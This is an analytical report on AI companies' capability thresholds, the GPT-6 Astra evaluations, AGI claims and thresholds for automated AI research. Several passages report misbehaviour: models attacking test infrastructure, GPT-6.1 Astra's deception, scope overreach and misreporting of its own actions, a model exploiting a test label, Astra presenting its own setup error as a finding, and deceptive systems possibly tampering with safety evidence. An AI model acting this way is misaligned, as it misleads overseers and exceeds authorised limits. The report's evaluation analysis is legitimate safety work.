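Any strong model will pass a saturated test, so the test is of little use for showing that a new model is safe. It can still support a precautionary High rating, because a pass gives no reason to lower the rating.

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction relevant to designing new threats. It ran them on both the ordinary version of Astra and a version trained not to refuse. The table gives the best reported score on each test.

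| Test | What the model predicts | Marker for Critical | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well altered shells of a gene-delivery virus package their contents | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How well bat coronavirus proteins work with receptors from different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
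| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear in a virus that infects bacteria | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra did not reach any of the four markers, and its score on the first was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The version without refusals did slightly better on two tests but worse on SHP2, where it scored 0.35 compared with 0.40 for the version with refusals, so removing refusals does not always produce a model's best score.

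OpenAI set the first of these markers with guidance from internal and external experts. It set the other three using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the last one it also used a statistical baseline built from earlier experiments. None of the four is a percentile of human performance. OpenAI calls the markers preliminary and expects to change them.

A model can reach Critical either by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen or by producing a regulated threat without human intervention. The four failures are better evidence that the model cannot do the first than that it cannot do the second. Developing a new pathogen requires design work, so if the tests are good proxies for that work, a model that fails them cannot give the expert the necessary help. Producing a regulated threat may require no design work, because the threat may already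 exist. It depends more on running equipment and correcting mistakes, which none of the four tests measures directly.

Two older tests that OpenAI is retiring show how a score can mislead. One gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without revealing that only one would. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". The other test asked for DNA sequences that would bind to particular proteins and used another AI model to grade them, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to reproduce the grader's mistakes. Astra scored far below the Critical marker on both tests.

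In SecureBio's tests, Astra had the highest scores the group had seen on its virology questions, scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens, and scored lower on a third test. On another measure, rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These mixed results are consistent with OpenAI's view that the model had not made a general leap in biology, though progress on long independent tasks is relevant to the path that the four Critical tests mostly leave out.

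### What can change a tier while the model stays the same

Better elicitation can reveal an ability that a model had all along. The model might complete a step it previously failed once an evaluator gives it a new tool, more time or better instructions. A change in access can also make a new assessment necessary. OpenAI's framework calls for one if the old assessment no longer fits after the company releases an existing model's weights or starts to let customers train it further.

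A revised threat model changes the list of necessary steps. If researchers found that attackers could complete a step without help, a model that had failed that step might then count as completing the path. A company can also remove a danger from its policy, as OpenAI did with persuasion, and then no test result can place a model in a tier for that danger. The rewrite of OpenAI's framework that Constantin reported in August 2026 could also change the thresholds for models already in use.

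New tests can supply evidence that the old ones could not. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that appeared in November. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results to test how well a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. EUREKA-Bench grades the accuracy and originality of new methods that a model proposes in computational biology. A third test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out by itself, so it is closer to the path involving production without human help. All three are exploratory. In the same system card, OpenAI separates the tests it uses to assess the High and Critical thresholds from those it includes for information. If OpenAI moved a test from the second group to the first, an old score on that test could count toward a tier for the first time.

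New evidence can also lower a tier. If laboratory studies showed that novices with Astra did no better than novices without it, OpenAI would have good grounds to withdraw the High rating, even though the model's test scores had not changed. A ladder rating can fall in a similar way. On the living benchmark that Morris and colleagues imagine, a system that had passed just enough tasks to rate Competent could drop to Emerging when testers added the next batch.

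## Models at high risk tiers and their distance from AGI

OpenAI rated several models High before it rated one Critical. On general tests from the same periods, those earlier models fell well short of AGI by most definitions. People disagree much more about whether GPT-6 Astra, the first model rated Critical, also falls short.

### The first High ratings

In June 2025, OpenAI outlined the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold in biology. In July, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software on a person's behalf, as High in biology and chemistry. It did the same for GPT-5 in August.

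GPT-5 had an AGI Score of 57% and got no points for storing long-term memories. A natural general measure of an agent is how much paid work it can do. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and data analysis, and human judges compare their results with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the index's release matched or beat the professional on only 2.5% of projects.

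These results are compatible with a High rating because the two kinds of test measure different things. A model can reach High in biology by giving useful advice to a novice, who then does the laboratory work. In a freelance project, the model has to finish the work to a client's standard, and one serious mistake can spoil it.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In the following months, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, on ARC-AGI-3, a general measure made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It also automated 6.3% of the freelance projects, so it was more useful at work than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

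### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

OpenAI decided on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. A few days of internal tests had shown large gains in cybersecurity and agentic coding. OpenAI had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

After the Hugging Face breach in July, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August under new security requirements. Four days later, it confirmed Astra's Critical rating.

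A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many specially protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. It could meet the first condition without using the attacks it produces, but the second requires it to run a whole operation. OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the first condition, and most of its published evidence concerns that condition.

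The most direct evidence came from two long laboratory trials, one on a widely used browser and one on an operating system. OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system trial, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into much greater control within 12 hours.

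Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges and did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's trials gave Astra many hours and up to 64 helper agents. Even so, the first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two such trials in detail. It withheld the products' names because people may still be using versions with the same flaws. This is a good reason, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how Astra met the "many" part of the condition.

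Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws during training inflated the score. It therefore built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39% on this version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Astra could not have memorised published solutions to the newer problems, so this large improvement supports the higher rating better than the perfect score does.

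On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying subscribers access in the following days. The released version refuses advanced tasks, such as writing an attack to prove that a flaw is real. The Critical rating therefore describes what the model can do without its safeguards, and subscribers should be able to use much less of that capability.

### Three ratings for one model

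At release, OpenAI gave Astra each of the three ratings its framework allows: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research.

OpenAI does not combine the three ratings into an overall tier, so calling Astra "a Critical model" describes only its highest rating. Its lowest rating was for work that might seem closer to ordinary programming. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which was below the marker OpenAI had set for High. The biology rating was again a precaution, based on a mix of passes and failures.

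### Brockman's claim and the replies

At a briefing for the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed the company had reached AGI. He was less sure whether Astra itself was the model that got there, saying "I think it might be about this model", and left readers to decide whether it qualified. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* takes its title from his closing words.

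Brockman put particular weight on Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, by filling in forms, working through spreadsheets and moving between websites. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in pieces. The Critical rating came in the same week as his claim but was based on different evidence, from attacks on protected software.

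The definition behind Brockman's claim is loose. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports his remarks alongside OpenAI's description of AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's charter has a stricter definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A model could seem smarter than most people in conversation and still fail the charter's test because it cannot finish enough jobs properly.

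Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both definitions in an interview with Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. She argued that "smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at what tasks or with what tools. The charter's wording depends on what a labour market happens to reward, and gives less weight to things such as care and ethical judgement. She does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to support the judgement. By the same reasoning, anyone who confidently denies that Astra is AGI would also need a stable definition.

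Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, and said he would "eat my hat" if nobody did. A few such tasks could rule out minimal AGI under Legg's proposed test, but not Competent AGI on Morris and colleagues' ladder, which requires success only on most tasks.

Walsh also suspected a commercial motive, because OpenAI must keep raising money and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang, who publicly agreed that AGI had arrived, runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast but suggested that it was "sort of" here. These commercial interests are a reason to examine the claim closely, but they do not show that it is false.

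The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, found Astra impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complains that enthusiasts got early access while sceptics did not.

### Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman also cited ARC-AGI-3, probably the best single piece of evidence for his view. Each of its games starts without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and found that people can solve all the games.

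ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores, which differ because of the scaffolding around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffolding, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with scaffolding that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

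Astra's advantage over people comes from the second setup, where it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI could solve the games, because it thought AI would need much more trial and error.

The scaffolding affected Astra's score more than how long it reasoned. With OpenAI's features and the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result with the standard scaffolding. This suggests that much of its difficulty in the standard setup came from losing track of earlier work, a weakness like the memory gap that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

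The 99.9% score is a fair measure of what the whole system can do, because developers can use OpenAI's features in their own products. The standard score is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% on that setup, which is still a very large jump between consecutive leading models.

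ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It called Astra's result meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. Astra's performance is therefore strong evidence that it can learn quickly in a small, unfamiliar world, but much weaker evidence that it could learn any human skill.

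### Broad indexes and real work

Other general measures rose much less between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, even though Astra reached a higher cybersecurity tier.

| Measure | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tier | Ability to carry out or assist attacks | High | Critical |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffolding | Learning unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
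| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI's index | Many benchmarks combined | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Many benchmarks combined | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra led Epoch's index at the time, but by only two points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee breaks down this result in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reporting that Astra set a record on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Fable 5.1 more than four points above Astra overall.

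Astra's improvement on the Artificial Analysis index may be small because gains in some areas were offset by losses in others. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis found that Astra had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on a knowledge test (51%, compared with 92%) and did better on long office tasks. It did worse on a test weighted by economic value, and on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Someone who followed only this index might have missed the change that led OpenAI to alter its safeguards.

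Astra showed mathematical ability beyond benchmarks by helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on a recent bound of 240. Few people could have contributed to that proof, but as with earlier examples of narrow brilliance, one such result is weak evidence of a model's abilities in other areas.

Epoch has also tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as a failure, because Epoch would reject or send back work of that quality from a person. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement. In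 one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models.

However, Epoch now partly automates a simple chart-making task. It removed the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index.

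These results are evidence against AGI under the charter's definition, since a model has not outperformed a person if someone must redo its work. They are weaker evidence against Competent AGI on the Levels of AGI, which requires only matching the median skilled adult. Epoch's staff may well be better than that median, and their work covers a small part of the range of cognitive tasks.

The Remote Labor Index samples a wider variety of jobs, and scores on it have risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of projects, over six times the best agent's share when the index was released, though Fable 5 also had better scaffolding. The Center for AI Safety did not include Astra in that round, but even a score twice as high as Fable 5's would leave most of the projects to people.

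Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, came closer to Brockman's view two months later, about a different model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition excludes most whole jobs because it leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world. He answers "almost" for Fable 5.2, and thinks its remaining gaps no longer come from simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. If so, Walsh's search for things any child can do may become less informative than tests like Epoch's, in which an expert has to find what is wrong with work that looks finished.

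### The model OpenAI shelved for its behaviour

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting its own actions.

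GPT-6 Astra had improved on this kind of behaviour. OpenAI had given models extremely hard or impossible tasks that they could try to get around by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in about half the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution that having no failures in such tests does not establish that a model will be reliable in other settings. GPT-6.1 Astra then showed that good behaviour in one version may not carry over to the next.

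Neither kind of scale grades these tendencies, because both measure what a model can do. An honest model and a deceptive one with the same skills would receive the same ratings on both. Even Google's threshold for stealth concerns whether a model can get around oversight, not whether it tends to try.

Under its policy, OpenAI considers a model's behaviour when judging whether safeguards are adequate. One danger of a model with Critical cybersecurity skills is that it might launch an attack without being asked, so OpenAI counts good alignment among the main protections and uses monitoring as a second layer. A new version that behaves worse may be too risky to release even if its abilities and tier have not changed.

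OpenAI made that judgement itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. In November OpenAI judged a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, fit for release. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the model for users' hardest projects.

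## Thresholds for automated AI research, where the two scales meet

All three companies also set thresholds for models that can do AI research. OpenAI calls this danger AI self-improvement. Unlike weapons or cyber attacks, it could make every other danger arrive sooner, because a model that does AI research well could speed up progress in virology, hacking and deception all at once. Anthropic warns that the threats in the rest of its policy could then develop very quickly.

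This can happen without anyone misusing the model, because the developer is the main user and wants the result. Several AI companies are trying to build a model that can do their own research, while none is trying to build one that can design a pandemic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes building an automated AI researcher safely as a company aim, and Fortune (2026) reports a target date of March 2028.

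OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks could emerge faster than its staff can find and deal with them, and that people might lose control of the system as a result. Anthropic notes that by then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. If those systems were deceptive, they could tamper with the evidence about themselves, so Anthropic wants analysts to allow for that possibility.

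Developers have one advantage in assessing this danger. Google may count its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside formal tests, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, though they might put much more into weapons.

### The definitions compared

| Threshold | What must be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Google, acceleration | People have used the model to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate | RAND Security Level 3 recommended; a safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |
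| Google, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | The same, with Security Level 4 |
| OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
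| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, and Risk Reports with outside review |

OpenAI's High threshold is the lowest of these, since the model only has to assist researchers. OpenAI intends it as a warning and wants to have made major investments in safety and security by then, because these investments need to be in place before a model reaches Critical.

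Google's automation threshold and Anthropic's replacement test look similar, but a model could meet one and not the other. Suppose a research team costs $10 million a year and a model could do all its work for $40 million. That is within Anthropic's limit, but Google would probably not call the costs comparable. The word "any" in Google's definition is also ambiguous. It most naturally means every team, but it could mean at least one, in which case a model could cross the threshold by automating the fairly routine work of one small team.

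Anthropic's replacement test covers its entire research staff, so a model would not meet it if even one speciality still needed people. The Levels of AGI are less strict, because a system needs to reach the standard only on most tasks, but they cover a much broader range of work than Anthropic's test, which is limited to one profession at one company.

Google recommends weaker security for acceleration than for automation because it expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's working methods. Someone who stole only the weights would benefit less.

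### The arithmetic of doubling

Anthropic measures a doubling in years of progress. As much progress must occur in one year as would normally take two. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Two such years give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold. More generally, for a pace k times the normal one:

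> Gain in one year = 9^k

The same formula gives a rough idea of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, although OpenAI counts generations of models and doesn't use effective scale.

| Pace of progress | Gain in six months | Gain in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Double, as in Anthropic's test | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Five times, as in OpenAI's Critical threshold | 243-fold | 59,049-fold |

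AI research can improve algorithms faster than developers can build data centres. If computing power still only tripled in a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach an 81-fold total gain. That is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year, so Anthropic's threshold is further off than "double" suggests. Anthropic also notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

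Anthropic compares the new pace with the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. One unusually quick release would therefore not count. The doubling must also plausibly owe a lot to automation rather than hiring or extra computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough that the overall pace stayed the same or fell. It reasoned that if the two effects kept offsetting each other, progress could continue at its current pace, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement.

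For example, suppose a chip shortage stops the growth in computing power, leaving only the threefold yearly gain from algorithms. AI tools then raise that gain to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would be without them, but the total gain is the same as in a normal year, so the doubling test is not met. If the shortage ended and computing power began to triple again, the yearly gain would rise to 27-fold without any improvement in the tools.

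Anthropic's decision makes sense for a threshold about speed, because other dangers would arrive no faster than before. But a company could come to rely heavily on AI models to do research without crossing the threshold, and then see progress jump when the other obstacle disappeared. The replacement test would provide some protection, but only if the models could replace the whole research staff.

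### Do thresholds based on results come too late?

Some of these thresholds concern what a model can do, such as Google's automation threshold and OpenAI's superhuman research scientist. Others require a result that has already happened, such as Google's acceleration threshold and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, which OpenAI calls a "lagging indicator". Anthropic's doubling test allows for both, since it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

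*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold would take effect too late. If "several months" means six, a fivefold pace would bring two and a half years' worth of progress before OpenAI had to halt development. The post rounds this to about three years. The calculation assumes that the pace jumps to five times normal and stays there, though the post's author expects it would keep rising. If "several" means three months, there would still be 15 months' worth of progress, or several generations of models at the 2024 pace.

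OpenAI's other route to Critical should take effect sooner, because a superhuman research scientist would presumably exist before it had sped up progress for months. The post rejects this route too, arguing that a model better than the best human researchers is already too advanced for a first red line.

OpenAI's other thresholds still apply in the meantime. If faster research produced a model with Critical hacking skills, the cybersecurity threshold would require a halt, no matter how long it took to gather evidence of self-improvement. But this protection depends on assessments keeping pace with progress. At five times the normal pace, the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports would bring 15 to 30 months' worth of progress, and safety margins based on past progress would be too small.

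Results are still worth tracking because tests of ability can misjudge how much a model speeds up research. A model may do well on research problems without making a laboratory faster, for instance if researchers are waiting for computing power to run experiments. It may also speed up the work more than one would expect from its scores. The objection that results come too late is a good reason not to rely on them alone, but they can still serve as a backstop. Anthropic's "observe or expect" is the best wording of the three because it lets the company act on a forecast without waiting for months of evidence.

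The post's complaint about measurement is harder to answer. OpenAI doesn't say what counts as a generation's worth of improvement, how to compare one release with another, or how many months "several" means. The post cites Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms take between 4.5 and 14.3 months to double in efficiency during pre-training. This threefold uncertainty also weakens the post's case for preferring Anthropic's twofold threshold to OpenAI's fivefold one. A lower threshold gives earlier warning only if someone can tell when progress has reached it, and a twofold change would be harder to distinguish from measurement error.

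The post instead proposes a limit based on the time horizon published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that the time horizon had reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. At the rate of growth the post assumes, that was about two years away.

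A fixed number would be clearer than OpenAI's wording, but evaluators would need a set of tasks that each take a skilled person two months. Those tasks would be slow and expensive to create, and a model that completed half of them might not speed up a company's progress. The number would work better as a trigger for outside review than as the only condition for a halt.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a rewrite of the framework and cited rapid progress in the company's own research as one reason for urgency. It did not respond to the post's criticisms or say whether the self-improvement thresholds would change.

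### GPT-6 Astra's self-improvement tests

To reach Astra's below-High rating in self-improvement, OpenAI used five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible |
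| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing small model in five hours on one chip |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning problems in the style of data science competitions |

Astra solved 32 of the 41 problems in the debugging test, a score of 78%. OpenAI considers debugging an early sign of research ability, because bugs waste computing power and delay experiments. Six of the problems concern alignment. In these, the model isn't told what to look for and has to rediscover bad behaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI had found in real experiments.

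The NanoGPT score is the share of training time a model saves, and the best human solution saves 72%. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that success on a small training run does not show that a model could design and manage a frontier run.

These tests are closer to real research than most benchmarks, but each gives the model a problem someone else chose. They also measure High only indirectly, because the threshold concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's whole research staff, and the system card's self-improvement section gives no estimate of that. The section also lists no outside evaluator, although Astra's biology and cybersecurity assessments both had one. The May post made the same complaint about GPT-5.5.

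Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI published figures showing that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, Fortune reports. OpenAI also said it had met its goal of creating an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

Astra's below-High rating is defensible even if every researcher has the equivalent of three agents working full time. Agent-workdays measure effort, and staff may throw much of the output away. An intern who needs well-defined tasks is also less useful than a mid-career engineer. The rating would be more convincing if OpenAI had explained how much faster its researchers now work than they did in 2024. A High rating would probably have changed little in practice, since it requires only security controls that Astra's other ratings already called for.

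Anthropic's policy does not say whether the company has crossed its own threshold, a question it leaves to the Risk Reports.

### The TasteVal study

OpenAI's tests mix research judgement with programming skill. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure judgement separately. The model being tested describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

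The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions as the models, and the best attempt became the human standard.

The main score compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same result:

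> Compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it needs 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

A second measure, which ignores computing time and compares only the final results, has doubled every 14.6 months without accelerating. Recent models reach a good solution much faster than earlier ones, but the quality of their final solutions has kept improving at the same rate.

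Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, using an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions. They found none with a major component that was new to the literature, and none among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions had none either, so this result doesn't show that people are more inventive on these tasks. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models could make the kind of discovery that might keep progress accelerating.

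The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Models may also perform worse when success is harder to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Frontier research rarely comes with a clear score. It also requires deciding which problems are worth solving, which TasteVal does not test.

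A multiplier of 2.3 therefore falls well short of Anthropic's doubling test, because it means only that the model makes better use of computing time on small, well-defined projects, and computing time is just one factor in how fast AI improves. The models do easily meet Anthropic's cost condition. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an average expert run, including salary. If models learn to do the rest of a researcher's job, cost is unlikely to keep them below the threshold.

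Jaffe and Sherburn also entered their trend into the AI Futures Model. This moved the model's median forecast for artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that research judgement improves as quickly on frontier projects as on their one-chip tasks.

### What crossing a threshold would show about AGI

Anthropic's policy already uses its threshold for automated AI research, but none of its weapons thresholds, as a general marker of capability. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that has crossed the research threshold, and some of Anthropic's promises about outside review and competitors depend on that label.

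A model that could replace a company's entire research staff would probably be at least Competent AGI on Morris and colleagues' ladder. It would have to learn new methods, notice its own mistakes, plan months ahead and explain its findings, abilities that are among the hardest to demonstrate in a short test. It would also need lasting memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero, or a workaround that could support long projects. Today's models already handle many other kinds of written work, so a model that also had these abilities would probably reach at least the median on most cognitive tasks.

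Evaluators would still have to check whether a model that can automate AI research qualifies as AGI. A model that worked entirely in text and code could replace AI researchers without understanding speech or images, and could lose up to 20 of the 100 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score. It would not necessarily meet OpenAI's charter definition either, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because AI research is a tiny part of that work.

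Reaching a threshold based on results is weaker evidence of generality. A narrow system that designed better algorithms might double the pace of AI progress, much as AlphaFold transformed one part of biology. Reaching OpenAI's High threshold would be even weaker evidence, because people would still direct the research.

AGI could also arrive before any of the higher research thresholds is reached. Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, but a top AI laboratory employs people who are far better than the median at their work. A system that met the higher standard in OpenAI's charter should be at least as useful as a mid-career engineer, so it should reach High. Astra's below-High rating is therefore evidence that it is not AGI in the charter's sense, although it could still meet the looser definition behind Brockman's claim.

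If a model crossed Google's automation threshold, its developer could use it to help fix its own remaining weaknesses. Those gaps might then close quickly, but a ladder rating describes what a system can do now, so the model would not reach the higher level until they had closed.

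## Safety plans built around a named level of general capability

Some safety plans prepare for a general level of capability, whatever dangers it brings. Google DeepMind has a research plan for a system near the top of its own capability ladder. OpenAI once promised to help a rival that came close to AGI, and it has set dates for building an automated researcher. A forum post proposes different measures for each of four phases of AGI.

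### Google DeepMind's plan for Exceptional AGI

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for Exceptional AGI, Level 4 of the Levels of AGI framework. They keep the framework's standard for that level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Neither source specifies how many tasks a system must perform at that standard.

Exceptional AGI is two levels above Competent AGI. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the plan, describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which is closer to Competent. Someone who read only the announcement could easily think the plan was for a weaker system.

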